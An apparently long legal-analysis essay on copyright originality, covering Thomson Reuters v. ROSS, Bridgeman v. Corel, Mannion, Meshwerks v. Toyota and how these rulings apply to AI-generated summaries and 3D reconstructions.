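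The judges tested this claim at oral argument on June 11, 2026, according to the transcript in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026). Davies said that Westlaw told its editors to take out any creativity and to track the opinion as closely as possible. Judge Bove turned to an example from ROSS's own brief, which set a headnote beside text from the *Seymour* opinion and presented it as a straightforward copy. ROSS had needed two sets of ellipses to line up the two. The editor had taken three sentences from a paragraph, removed citations and condensed what was left. Bove saw discretion in this, though he did not think it showed remarkable creativity.

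Davies replied that there may have been discretion, but that the same was true in *Feist*. This understates the difference, because Rural printed the same basic details for every telephone customer, while the editor of the *Seymour* headnote had to decide which parts of the paragraph a lawyer would need. Montgomery-Reeves asked whether someone who summarised ten pages of her writing in one page would be copying. Davies said no, but maintained that headnotes were not summaries. That is hard to accept for headnotes that reduce a full paragraph to a sentence or two.

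Dale Cendali, arguing for Thomson Reuters, told the Third Circuit that if everyone in the room wrote a headnote for the same case, their headnotes would probably differ. She also relied on *Callaghan v. Myers*, an 1888 Supreme Court decision that upheld copyright in a court reporter's own additions to opinions. Thomson Reuters also had copyright registrations for Westlaw, so ROSS had to overcome a presumption that the copyright was valid.

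On September 29, 2026, the court upheld Bibas's judgment. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court held the editors' decisions in writing the headnotes showed the minimal "creative spark" that *Feist* requires. The editors had to decide which legal issue each headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, how to describe the point accurately and concisely, and how to make the headnote understandable without the opinion.

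The holding is consistent with *Southco*. A rule that 1 means aluminium determines which digit the employee writes, but an editor told to include only the essential facts must still decide which facts are essential. The instruction to follow the opinion's language narrows that choice, and for some headnotes it may leave very little. The reasoning in *ROSS* is therefore most persuasive for headnotes like the 2,243, whose wording differed from that of the opinions.

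The court also rejected ROSS's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and meant to compete directly with it. ROSS's tool was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to distinguish the tool from generative AI.

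### Merger

A text can be original and still lose protection through merger, the rule that Birch applied to BellSouth's alphabetical listings. Merger denies copyright when an idea can be worded in only a few ways, because owning those wordings would in practice mean owning the idea. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a federal appeals court refused to protect a short rule explaining how to enter a sales contest. A handful of copyrights could have covered every way of writing the rule and stopped anyone else from running the same kind of contest.

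ROSS's supporters argued that headnotes have the same problem. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists ten outside briefs supporting ROSS and twelve supporting Thomson Reuters. One of the ten came from a group of legal technology companies that included Free Law Project. Frank (2025) wrote for Free Law Project, in *Free Law Project and Legal Tech Innovators File Amicus Brief*, that the case would affect whether new research tools could compete and make the law more accessible.

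The argument starts from the purpose of a headnote, which must be short and correct and must report the court's rule rather than the editor's opinion. Lawyers care about exact wording, since replacing "may" with "must" can change the law being described. An editor therefore has less freedom than someone summarising a novel. Bibas's own example is the *Feist* definition of originality, which is hard to state in one sentence without using most of the same words.

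Bibas rejected the merger defence for all 2,243 headnotes, and the appeals court upheld his judgment. Authors Alliance, a non-profit that had filed a brief supporting ROSS, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges had got merger "spectacularly wrong".

Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS's experts had admitted they could have analysed the opinions and written questions themselves. At the argument, Montgomery-Reeves asked whether ROSS could have started from the same opinion and formulated its own questions, and Davies agreed that it could. This shows that ROSS did not need Westlaw to build its tool, but not that people working independently would have found many different ways to express each point.

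The headnotes themselves are better evidence. ROSS's expert had found that the wording of all 2,243 differed significantly from the opinions, so each point could be put in at least two ways, the court's and the editor's. But merger can also apply when there are only a few ways to put a point, and we cannot tell from two examples how many others exist.

The merger argument depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the idea. If the idea is "what this opinion decided", an editor can choose among several points, facts and levels of detail, and merger looks implausible. If it is one particular rule of law, an editor has far fewer ways to state it accurately in a sentence. The court found originality partly in the choice of which issue to cover, but that choice is not relevant to merger once the issue is settled and only the wording remains.

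*Maclean Hunter* involved a more extreme version of this problem. The idea that a certain car is worth $4,000 can hardly be written except as "$4,000". The appeals court refused to apply merger, partly because that could have left almost any compilation without protection. It also distinguished ideas that help people understand or solve something from ideas that mainly reflect an author's taste or opinion, and was more willing to protect the second kind. That distinction does not help Thomson Reuters much, because a useful headnote tells the reader what the court held rather than giving the editor's opinion, as a car valuation does.

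The strongest position is probably between the two sides. A headnote that combines facts and reasoning from several paragraphs can be written in many ways, so merger should not apply to it. A one-sentence definition taken almost directly from the court may have very few accurate alternatives. Courts would have to examine headnotes one at a time, as Bibas did for copying. This would be slow and expensive, but it would avoid treating every headnote the same way.

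### The same sentence from an editor and a model

Suppose a judge writes, "The lease ended in February, but the landlord took rent for March, April and May without complaint, and we hold that he thereby agreed to a tenancy from month to month." An editor summarises this as "A landlord who accepts rent after a lease ends agrees to a month-to-month tenancy." A language model that has never seen this summary receives the opinion and the editor's guidelines, and returns exactly the same sentence.

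No court has decided this case, so this analysis is inferred from the rulings. The editor chose to report the landlord's agreement, left out the three months and the lack of complaint, and turned a decision about one landlord into a general rule. These choices resemble those the Third Circuit counted as creative, so the sentence is probably original. It arguably overstates what the judge decided, but poor quality does not prevent copyright. The copyright owner could still lose on merger if there were few other ways to make the point.

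The model's sentence contains the same omissions and the same general rule, but no person made those choices. If the user had supplied only the opinion and the standard guidelines, the sentence would probably have no copyright under the human authorship rule applied in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, so anyone could copy it. *Southco* does not quite cover this situation, because Southco's rules left nothing to choose, while the model's instructions allowed many different summaries.

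A competitor could therefore copy the model's sentence freely but might infringe by copying the editor's, even though the words are identical. Copyright allows others to arrive at the same words independently. A publisher that sued would have to show that a human editor wrote its sentence and that the competitor copied it from the editor's version.

The second part could become harder to prove. Bibas inferred copying because LegalEase had access to Westlaw and its questions looked more like the headnotes than like the opinions. If models with no access to the headnotes regularly produced the same wording, a close resemblance would be weaker evidence of copying.

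Such coincidences would also strengthen the case for merger. One match proves little, but a court could compare a hundred summaries written by models given only the opinion and the guidelines. If nearly all used the same words, that would suggest the point had few natural expressions, whereas wide variation would give Thomson Reuters the better argument. The models could not have learned from Westlaw's headnotes, because then they might agree only because they had learned the same house style.

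## Photographs of old paintings: Bridgeman v. Corel (1999)

In the late 1990s, a trial judge in New York decided that exact photographs of old paintings have no copyright. Such a photograph shows only what the painter put on the canvas, just as a headnote copied word for word from a judge's opinion contains only the judge's words. This is true even if the photographer needed expensive lights and years of practice. The ruling worried museums, which had long claimed copyright in photographs of their collections.

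The Bridgeman Art Library, an English company with an office in New York, marketed reproductions of paintings owned by museums and other collections. The paintings were in the public domain, meaning no copyright covered them. Bridgeman obtained photographs from the owners or from freelance photographers and kept them as large colour transparencies, positive images on film like slides. It licensed the transparencies to customers and gave away low-resolution versions on CD-ROM as a catalogue.

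Corel, a Canadian software company, sold a set of seven CD-ROMs with 700 digital reproductions of well-known European paintings. Customers could also download images from Corel's website for a few dollars each, according to the trade report *Bridgeman Art Library Sues Corel* (Pickerell, 1998). Bridgeman sued over about 120 of the images. Corel said they came from 35-millimetre slides owned by a Californian company called Off the Wall, which had apparently gone out of business.

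Bridgeman had no direct evidence that Corel had copied its transparencies. It argued that Corel must have done so because the museums strictly limited access to the paintings and some had authorised no other transparencies. This inference was weak. Matz (2000), in the law-review note *Bridgeman Art Library, Ltd. v. Corel Corp*, reports that Bridgeman later admitted there were other possible sources for 119 of the 120 images.

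### British law, then American law

Judge Lewis Kaplan of the Southern District of New York first ruled for Corel in *Bridgeman Art Library, Ltd. v. Corel Corp* (1998). The Copyright Act has no rule for deciding which country's law applies, so he treated copyright as a kind of property and looked for the country most closely connected with it. Bridgeman was British and had first published the photographs in Britain, where many of the paintings were located. Kaplan concluded that British law determined whether the photographs had a copyright, and American law determined whether Corel had infringed it in the United States.

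British law also required originality, and Kaplan found none. According to Swan Turton, a London law firm, Bridgeman argued that its images were original because of the change of medium from paint to film, the artistic talent that photography requires, and the attached colour bars, which were reference strips for checking that the colours matched the painting. Kaplan answered that even if the bars made an image original, the copyright would cover only the bars, and Corel's images had no bars.

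After losing, Bridgeman asked Kaplan to reconsider. It pointed to an American registration certificate for its transparency of *The Laughing Cavalier* and to *Graves' Case*, an 1869 English decision. The Wallace Collection, a London museum associated with Bridgeman, filed a brief in support. William Patry, who had written a treatise on copyright, sent Kaplan an unsolicited letter arguing that British law should not have applied.

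Kaplan was annoyed because Bridgeman could have raised all of this earlier and had not cited the case it now called decisive. He thought this was reason enough to refuse a rehearing, but granted one because the issues were important to people outside the dispute.

Patry argued that American courts cannot enforce a foreign copyright in an unoriginal work, because the Constitution lets Congress protect only original ones. Kaplan was not sure, because the Supreme Court had once allowed Congress to carry out a treaty on migratory birds with a law that might otherwise have exceeded its powers, and Congress might be able to carry out copyright treaties the same way. He did not have to decide this. When Congress implemented the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, it let foreign authors claim protection in American courts only under the Copyright Act, which covers only original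 works. Kaplan therefore applied American law in 1999, and Bridgeman lost again.

### Why skill and accurate colour did not count

In *Bridgeman Art Library, Ltd. v. Corel Corp*, Kaplan (1999) agreed that probably the overwhelming majority of photographs are original. But he held that "slavish copying" is not original, "although doubtless requiring technical skill and effort". He quoted the phrase "slavish copying" from a leading treatise and relied on *Feist*, which rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine.

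Bridgeman's own evidence strongly supported this conclusion. Lady Bridgeman, the company's head, testified that the transparencies were meant to be as true to the paintings as possible, and another witness explained that the colour bars served the same purpose. The photographers added less of their own the more accurately they worked. They were in much the same position as the employees who assigned Southco's part numbers.

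Kaplan compared the transparencies to photocopies, which Bridgeman conceded were not original. Bridgeman replied that taking a good photograph requires more skill than pressing a button. Kaplan thought this made no difference, since the photographers had used their skill only to copy. The registration certificate did not help Bridgeman either, because the undisputed facts showed that the photograph was not original.

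*Graves' Case* was a better argument for copyright in photographs of paintings than Kaplan's treatment of it suggests. In deciding in 1869 whether photographs of engravings could have copyright, Justice Blackburn struggled to define an "original photograph", because every photograph copies some object. If a photograph of Westminster Abbey is original, a photograph of a painting may be too. Kaplan replied that British law had developed since then and that a modern treatise doubted the case was still good law. A more direct answer is that someone photographing the Abbey must choose a viewpoint, a time of day and what to leave out, whereas an exact photograph of a painting keeps the choices the painter already made.

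Matz describes a guide that supports Kaplan, by Sheldan Collins, a former photographer at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Collins lines the camera up with the exact centre of the picture and places matching lights at equal distances on either side. But photographing a painting may involve more choice than this suggests. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Swiss publisher Skira found a new way to photograph paintings, working close up under very strong light to reveal depths of colour that people could not see in ordinary light. A slide librarian at Berkeley also showed Matz two slides of the same work. The one from the early 1970s looked yellowish and metallic, and the newer one looked softer and sharper.

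These examples show that two "exact" photographs can differ, but the differences are not always creative. The yellowish tint may come from the film or the lighting of the period. Skira has a much stronger case because it deliberately showed the paintings in a way gallery visitors would not see them. Bridgeman could not use this argument because it had insisted that its pictures looked as much like the paintings as possible.

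### Mezzotints and a toy bank

Kaplan relied on a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, about a toy bank. At first sight, that decision conflicts with the same court's ruling on mezzotints in *Alfred Bell*.

According to the trial opinion in *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.* (Smith, 1947), a British print dealer hired three engravers to make eight mezzotints of well-known paintings, including Gainsborough's *Blue Boy*. The defendants photographed the mezzotints and sold colour lithographs made from them.

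To make a mezzotint, an engraver roughens a copper plate by rocking a toothed tool across it in many directions. The engraver traces the outlines of the painting onto the plate from a photograph, then scrapes the rough surface to different depths to produce light and shade. Someone inks the plate by hand in colour before each print. Smith found that this process could not reproduce a painting exactly and that no two engravers would interpret one identically. When he compared mezzotints of the same painting by different engravers, he saw differences in the facial expressions and, in one pair, also in a large flower and the sitter's bun.

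The appeals court agreed. Judge Frank (1951), in *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc. et al*, wrote that an author need only contribute "something more than a 'merely trivial' variation", something recognisably the author's own. His opinion mentions a clap of thunder that makes a copyist's hand slip. In a footnote, Frank added Plutarch's story of a painter who could not paint the foam around a horse's mouth. The painter threw a sponge in anger, and the splash produced the effect he wanted.

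The toy bank case, *L. Batlin & Son v. Snyder*, came 25 years later. The original was an eleven-inch cast-iron Uncle Sam who drops a coin into a carpetbag when someone presses a lever. Its design patent from 1886 had long expired. Jeffrey Snyder had a sculptor model a nine-inch version, which a company in Hong Kong made in plastic. Snyder registered a copyright in this version. According to Quimbee's *L. Batlin & Son, Inc. v. Snyder*, one of the changes was that the eagle held leaves instead of arrows, because the arrows did not come out properly in plastic at the smaller size.

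Because of Snyder's registration, customs officers stopped a rival merchant, Batlin, from importing similar plastic banks. Batlin asked a court to order Snyder to cancel the copyright's customs registration. The trial judge, Metzner, looked at the iron and plastic banks at a hearing and ruled for Batlin (*L. Batlin & Son, Inc. v. Snyder*, 1975). *Originality Requirement in Reproductions of Public Domain Works* (Young, 1977) recounts that three appeal judges then reversed the ruling, mainly because the sculptor had needed special skill and training. But the full court reheard the case in 1976 and sided with Batlin. Judge Oakes required "at least some substantial variation", more than a change of medium might cause. He feared that protecting tiny differences would "put a weapon for harassment in the hands of mischievous copiers".

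Frank would have given copyright to a copyist startled by thunder, while Oakes refused it for the work of a trained sculptor who had made some changes on purpose. The two cases are easier to reconcile if we separate the size of a change from its cause. Frank said that an accident may produce a "sufficiently distinguishable" variation, which the copyist can then adopt, but not that every slip of the hand is enough. The sculptor's leaves in the eagle's claws were deliberate but too minor to earn copyright.

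The cases also differ in how much freedom the copyists had. Young explains that the plastic bank differed from the iron one because it had to be made in a single mould. Other sculptors working in the same plastic at the same size would probably have made similar adjustments. The engravers, by contrast, had to decide how deep to scrape every part of the plate, and Smith could see that their choices differed.

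This is a better test than asking whether the copyist meant to be faithful. Frank thought the engravers had not intended to imitate the paintings, but Smith had found that they tried to reproduce them faithfully. If Smith was right, their copyright depended on how much the mezzotint process left them to decide. Bridgeman's photographers had the same aim, but photography let them get much closer to the original.

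In *Gracen v. Bradford Exchange* (1983), which Matz quotes, Judge Richard Posner gave a practical reason for requiring more than a small difference. If two artists each make a nearly exact copy of the *Mona Lisa*, the copies will look alike whether or not the second artist used the first one's copy. If the first artist could sue, a court would find it very hard to tell who had copied what. Bridgeman's claim had this problem, because any accurate picture of the same painting would resemble its transparency.

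Frank's remark about accidents is harder to reconcile with *Feist*. A slip of the hand involves no creative choice, so any creativity must lie in deciding to keep the result. Someone who generates many AI pictures and keeps one could make a similar argument. But Frank was describing a person making a picture by hand, and he did not say choosing a picture made by someone or something else would be enough. The remark was also unnecessary to the decision, since nobody had found that the engravers' variations were accidents.

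### Three ways a photograph can be original

Kaplan ruled on photographs again six years later, in a case about a portrait of the basketball player Kevin Garnett. The photographer Jonathan Mannion had taken it in 1999 for the magazine *SLAM*. An advertising agency later used an altered version, with permission, to plan a billboard for Coors Light beer. The agency then hired someone else to photograph a different man in a similar pose, with similar clothes and jewellery, against a cloudy sky, and Mannion sued.

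To work out what Mannion's copyright covered, Kaplan (2005), in *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company*, distinguished three kinds of originality, drawing on a British treatise:

- Rendition is how the photograph shows its subject, including the angle, the light and shade, and the effects of filters or exposure.
- Timing means capturing the right moment. Kaplan's example was Thomas Mangelsen's photograph of a salmon that seems to be jumping into a bear's open mouth.
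- Creation of the subject means arranging the scene in front of the camera. In *Rogers v. Koons*, a photographer had posed a couple on a bench with eight puppies on their laps.

If a photograph's originality lies in its rendition or timing, other people can photograph the same object or scene. Mangelsen cannot stop anyone from photographing bears catching salmon. But if the photographer created the scene, others may infringe by recreating it, even in another medium. The defendants in *Rogers* lost because they had turned the couple and the puppies into a sculpture.

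Kaplan also corrected the lists of creative choices that courts had been compiling since the Oscar Wilde case. Some, including one he had quoted in his 1999 opinion, listed the choice of camera, film or lens. He now explained that such choices count only if they affect the picture. Bridgeman's photographers may have chosen their equipment expertly, but they still produced copies of paintings.

The three kinds of originality give different answers for a flat scan, a photograph of a sculpture and a portrait:

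| Kind of originality | Flat scan of a painting | Photograph of a sculpture | Portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendition | None, if the scan is accurate | Angle, lighting and background | Angle, lighting and background |
| Timing | None | Usually little, though daylight on an outdoor statue changes | The moment of an expression or gesture |
| Creation of the subject | The painter's | The sculptor's | The photographer's, as far as he or she arranged the scene |

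A photograph of a sculpture is therefore usually original, although its copyright does not cover the sculpture. Another photographer may photograph the same statue, and could probably choose the same side if it is the obvious one. Reese, a law professor who has written about museums and public-domain paintings, also notes that three-dimensional works may raise different issues. A scan that records an object from every side, as in *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, is closer to a scan of a painting because nobody has to choose a view.

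Mannion's portrait was original in its rendition because of its unusual low angle and distinctive lighting. He had also helped create the subject by posing Garnett against the sky and telling him to wear plain clothes with as much jewellery as possible, and to look "chilled out". The defendants argued that Garnett had chosen the clothes, jewellery and pose himself. Kaplan replied that Mannion had still orchestrated the scene, and that the image had to be judged as a whole rather than item by item. The Oscar Wilde case had left open how the sitter's share in the pose affects authorship. Under Kaplan's reasoning, a photographer can be the author without planning every detail. Mannion still could not stop others from photographing Garnett or using a cloudy sky.

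### How far the ruling reached

A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed *Bridgeman*. Several later decisions, including *Carell v. Shubert Organization* and *Maharishi Hardy Blechman v. Abercrombie & Fitch*, cite the 1998 opinion on questions of jurisdiction or foreign rights, not originality. *Mannion* supports the ruling on originality, but the same judge wrote both opinions. More important support came in 2008, when a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to digital models of cars in *Meshwerks*.

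An older decision went the other way. In *Alva Studios v. Winninger* (1959), another New York trial court protected a reduced-scale copy of a work of art, partly because making it so exactly had taken great skill. Matz points out that Kaplan never discussed this case, but *Alva* is difficult to defend after *Feist*. *Bridgeman* is persuasive mainly because it follows from *Feist* and *Batlin*, which carry more authority than a single trial judge's decision.

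American museums had reasons to expect a different ruling. NINCH, a coalition that worked on putting cultural collections online, explains that museums relied on the very low standard of originality and on the Copyright Act's mention of "art reproductions" as works that can be protected. In 1984, two legal writers quoted by Matz advised museums to "always claim copyright" in reproductions on posters and postcards. But before Kaplan ruled, a lawyer for the Museum of Modern Art in New York had acknowledged that a photograph of a flat public-domain work might not be original enough.

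In Britain, the Museum Copyright Group responded with an opinion from a leading barrister that photographs of paintings can have copyright under English law. The group's chairman said the opinion gave museums the confidence to keep releasing photographs, but that they would always need contracts as well. An American judge cannot settle British law, though the group had an interest in the answer. The European Union legislated on such photographs in 2019.

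A museum can keep much of its control without copyright because it owns the painting. Reese describes how museums can also control images of public-domain works by owning the transparencies. A museum may ban cameras, commission its own photographs and lend them only to publishers who agree to pay for each use. A publisher that refuses can take its own photograph only if the museum lets its photographer in. But these contracts have the same weakness as ProCD's licence, because a stranger who scans a poster made from the museum's photograph has not agreed to their terms.

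### Who should pay for the photographs

The best argument for museums' fees is financial. Photographing a collection well costs money, and a company that copies the photographs pays none of it. Businesses also use public-domain paintings to sell products. A Hershey's advertisement, for example, showed a Van Gogh self-portrait holding a chocolate bar. It seems reasonable for such companies to contribute to the museums that look after the paintings. The Wallace Collection warned that Kaplan's ruling would deprive public collections of income from these fees.

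Kaplan replied that the fees showed only what museums wanted the law to be, and that the Wallace Collection should take its complaint to Parliament. This reply answers the legal argument but not the financial one. Matz thought Bridgeman had enough incentive to continue without copyright, because publishers and advertisers would still pay for the high-quality transparencies they needed. This was convincing in 2000, when a low-resolution CD-ROM was a poor substitute for a large transparency. But Matz also recognised that Bridgeman would be in danger if others could make high-resolution copies, and now anyone can copy a digital file without losing quality.

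A stronger reply is that copyright would give museums far more than they spent on the photography. Each new photograph would start a new copyright lasting for decades, so a museum that barred other photographers could control a painting's image long after the painter's copyright had ended. Owners of exact photographs could also threaten anyone who used a similar image, and that person would have to prove where their image came from. Museums can still charge for taking a new photograph or supplying a high-quality file. Some give up even that income. In 2017, the Metropolitan Museum of Art released about 375,000 images of public-domain works for anyone to use free of charge.

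## Digital models of cars: Meshwerks v. Toyota (2008)

The digital car models in *Meshwerks* took much more handwork than Bridgeman's photographs. Meshwerks, the Utah company that built them, said its staff had placed about 90% of the points in the models by hand. It still lost, because the finished models showed only what Toyota's designers had already created.

### Building a car from points

In 2003, Toyota and its advertising agency, Saatchi & Saatchi, were planning the campaign for the next year's vehicles and wanted digital models instead of photographs. After even a small design change, a photographer would have to shoot a whole fleet again, whereas a computer user could change a digital car's shape, colour or surroundings with a few clicks. They hired Grace & Wild, which gave the first two stages of the work to Meshwerks.

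In *Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc.*, Judge Gorsuch (2008) described these stages in Meshwerks's modeling. Employees covered each vehicle with a grid of tape. They ran a jointed measuring arm, connected to a computer, over the vehicle and recorded every point where the tape crossed. Software then joined the points with lines to make a mesh, or wire frame, that looked roughly like the car.

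Meshwerks's modellers corrected this mesh on screen, which the company called "sculpting". The arm could not accurately measure wheels, headlights, door handles or the Toyota emblem, so the modellers recreated these by hand from photographs. They also moved points that the arm had measured, to make the car look convincingly three-dimensional on a flat screen. Each vehicle took 80 to 100 hours.

The models Meshwerks delivered had no colour, shading, lighting or background. Grace & Wild made the mesh finer and added colour, texture, lighting and animation. The agency then put the results into advertisements.

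Meshwerks said it had agreed to the use of its models in only one television commercial, and it sued when they appeared in other advertising. It had registered its copyrights, so Toyota and the other defendants had to show that they were invalid. Judge Campbell of the federal trial court in Utah ruled for the defendants without a trial and declined to hear Meshwerks's separate claim for breach of contract. Three appeals judges unanimously upheld her decision.

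### Taking the car out of the picture

Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the appeals court's opinion. He started with Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. Wilde's face did not originate with Sarony, so the copyright covered only what Sarony had contributed, such as the pose and lighting.

Another appeals court had applied the same idea to advertising photographs of a blue bottle of Skyy vodka. It held in 2000 that the photographs could be protected by copyright because of their lighting, angle and background. In 2003, it held that another photographer's pictures of the bottle did not infringe, because the two sets had only the bottle in common. Gorsuch concluded that a court should disregard the object and look at what the claimant has added.

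Judge Gorsuch found nothing original to Meshwerks in the models once he set aside the design of the cars. Meshwerks had not placed the cars on a road or in front of a palm tree, and had not chosen the lighting or the angle of view. Grace & Wild and the advertising agency decided how the cars would look in the advertisements. Toyota's designers had created the shapes, and at least six of the eight vehicles still had design patents. Reproducing those shapes on a screen did not make them original to Meshwerks.

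Gorsuch accepted that the work had taken great skill, but wrote that "we look only at the final product, not the process". Even creative work along the way does not guarantee copyright if the result contains nothing original. He also doubted that *Alva Studios*, which had protected a copy of a Rodin sculpture because of the skill needed to make it, was still good law after *Feist*.

Gorsuch found "additional support" for his conclusion in Meshwerks's aim. Under the purchase order, Meshwerks was to "digitize and model" the vehicles, and the company had said that its modellers were not trying to redesign them. Gorsuch reasoned that someone who sets out to copy is far more likely to produce a copy. But he added that an artist who creates something by accident does not lose copyright for lack of intent. Intent is therefore evidence of whether a work is a copy, but an intent to copy does not automatically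 rule out copyright.

### Realism and originality

Patry, the treatise author who had written to Kaplan about *Bridgeman*, thought the trial court had given too much weight to accuracy. In *Not Model Decision* (2006), he pointed out that superrealist paintings are meant to be mistaken for photographs and architectural drawings must be accurate, yet both can have copyright. The law blog Schwimmer Legal similarly accused the appeals court of "conflating fidelity with originality".

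Gorsuch's filtering test answers most of this objection. A superrealist painter who chooses the scene, the viewpoint and the light contributes something besides the objects in the picture, unlike a painter who exactly copies someone else's photograph. After the appeal, Patry (2008) wrote in *A Model Opinion Affirmed* that the opinion was "well-written and persuasive" and that the question was closer than he had thought, though treating realistic depiction as unoriginal still bothered him.

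According to Patry's extracts from the trial opinion, Meshwerks argued more specifically that a perfectly accurate model would be worthless because it would not look three-dimensional on a screen, and that no two digital models of an object are exactly alike. The defendants conceded that, "in a manner of speaking", depicting the cars took "creative judgments". This suggests the modellers had more freedom than someone photographing a painting, and perhaps almost as much as the mezzotint engravers.

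The judge in the mezzotint case could see different facial expressions in two engravings of the same painting. Meshwerks needed to show comparable differences, such as two modellers giving the same car a noticeably different character. Merely spacing the wires differently to make the model more efficient would be a technical choice.

Meshwerks also asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that it had registered the computer programs behind the models rather than the images. A reader of Patry's blog had compared the models to digital fonts. The Copyright Office does not register the shapes of letters, but it may register a program that draws them if the instructions are original. The same distinction could have helped Meshwerks, which accused the defendants of reusing its files. But a file that mostly lists the positions of points on a car is closer to Rural's list of telephone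 numbers than to a program whose author chose how to write the instructions.

### What a modeller can still own

Digital models can still qualify for copyright under the ruling. Gorsuch wrote that a model of a Toyota could be original because of its shading, lighting, angle, background or "other choices". He gave no opinion on Grace & Wild's finished versions, which had several of these features. Someone who exaggerates a car's curves for a cartoon or models an imaginary vehicle has an even clearer claim.

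Readers of Patry's blog complained that merely adding a background might earn copyright when 100 hours of careful modelling did not. This seems unfair as a way to reward work, but the modeller's copyright would cover only the background and how it was combined with the car. Anyone could still make another plain model of the same vehicle.

Toyota's lawyer wrote in Warner Norcross + Judd's *The Time Judge Gorsuch Brought Copyright Law into the 21st Century* that Meshwerks had created new files but "nothing conceptually new", and that the distinction also matters for virtual and augmented reality. For example, a game studio that scans a real street could own the characters and lighting it adds, but not the shapes of the existing buildings.

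### Two identical files

Suppose an artist models an imaginary dragon on her computer and sells plastic figurines printed from the file. A hobbyist buys one and scans it so precisely that the two files match point for point. If a court really looked only at the final product, it would have to give both people a copyright or neither, even though the hobbyist copied a dragon the artist invented and may have infringed her copyright.

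Like the two poets who write the same poem, two people can each have a copyright in identical files if neither copied. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.14 Copyright Infringement—Originality*, jurors consider whether the author copied the work from another. They cannot tell this from the dragon files alone.

The rule makes more sense if it applies only to the creativity half of the *Feist* test. A difficult or imaginative process cannot make an uncreative result creative. But a court still has to know where the result came from to decide the other half, independent creation. Gorsuch considered who had designed the cars and what Grace & Wild had hired Meshwerks to do.

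A court could therefore ask who created each feature of the dragon. The artist might produce sketches, earlier versions and an editing history, while the hobbyist would have scan data and a figurine that predated the scan. The court would exclude everything that came from the figurine and ask whether the hobbyist had added anything creative. If he had given the dragon a second head of his own design, he might have a claim to that head, provided he had permission to adapt the artist's work.

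*Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kaiser, Song and Frankel, 2025) proposes a similar test for photographs and AI images, under which a choice would count only if it foreseeably produces an expressive feature in the finished work. When a Meshwerks modeller moved a point on a door, the foreseeable result was a door that looked more like Toyota's.

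This test also addresses Szynol's complaint that courts judge exact copies by their content but other photographs by the photographer's choices. Kaiser and colleagues would require the choices and the content to be connected. But some photographs that courts now protect might then lose their copyright. One appeals court, for example, protected a dentist's before-and-after pictures partly because he had chosen a camera, taken close-ups and photographed his patient smiling. Kaiser and colleagues doubt that anyone taking such pictures would have done much differently.

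### Photogrammetry

Many people now make three-dimensional models by photogrammetry. They photograph an object from many sides, sometimes with a phone, and software calculates its shape from the pictures. Each photograph may be original because of its angle or lighting. But viewers can view the finished model from any side, so the photographer's choice of angle usually disappears.

Lighting in the photographs can carry over into the model, because the software also takes surface colours from them and may include shadows. Someone who lit a statue dramatically and kept those shadows in the model would have a claim that Meshwerks lacked, but someone who lit it evenly to record every detail probably would not.

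*3D Models & Rights Management* (Wallace and Farmer, 2024) examined 4,646 models of heritage objects and sites on Europeana, an online platform for European collections. The institutions that supplied the models claimed new copyright in 93% of them, and the study estimated that about three-quarters of those claims were probably unjustified. The estimate is rough because the study assumed a model was a faithful copy if the institution had not described any creative changes.

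Wallace and Farmer mainly applied European law, but their reasoning is close to Gorsuch's. They treat decisions about camera height, lenses and software as mostly technical when the aim is accuracy. They also find it ironic that spending more money and effort on accuracy makes a model less likely to be original. *Combatting Copyright Overreach* says that American museums make similar claims, contrary to what it considers the best reading of the case law.

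*3D Digitisation of Cultural Heritage* points out that restoration can affect whether a digital model is original. A technician who fills a small hole to match the surrounding stone is doing much the same as Meshwerks did with the headlights. Someone who designs new arms for an armless statue may own the design of the arms, but not the rest of the statue. Wallace and Farmer think a reconstruction of the town around a castle could also be original if it required creative interpretation of old pictures and records.

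### AI reconstruction

Some newer methods also start with photographs but do not produce a mesh. Gaussian splatting, for example, represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs, which software adjusts until they match the photographs. Under *Meshwerks*, this adjustment adds no more originality than joining measured points with lines.

*GuardMarkGS* (2026) presents a way to mark such scenes so that owners can trace copies and discourage editing. It suggests using the method in digital heritage and virtual film production. The marks may help show where a file came from, but they cannot show that its contents are original. A film studio that designed and lit its own set could have copyright in the scene it captured, whereas a museum that accurately scanned an ancient vase would not.

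Other AI systems build a digital model of an object from one or a few photographs and have to predict what the unseen sides look like. Suppose a user uploads a picture of the front of a chair, and the system adds carved roses to the back that the real chair does not have. The digital model is no longer an exact copy, and a court looking only at the product might find the roses creative. But the user did not design them, so they raise the same problem as the details that Gemini added to the picture of the cat.

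*Meshwerks* does not settle this question, because the points in Meshwerks's models came either from measurements or from people. If the user corrects the back to match the real chair, she is copying, as Meshwerks's modellers were, but she can claim copyright in a carving she designs herself to replace the roses.

### Why the ruling binds the federal court in Colorado

The Tenth Circuit hears appeals from the federal trial courts in six states, including Utah and Colorado. Those courts must follow its published opinions unless the full Tenth Circuit, the Supreme Court or a change in the law overrides them. *Meshwerks* is a published opinion, marked "PUBLISH" on its first page. By contrast, the Tenth Circuit's *Baltazar v. Shinseki* (2012), an employment case from Colorado, states that it "is not binding precedent" except in a few situations.

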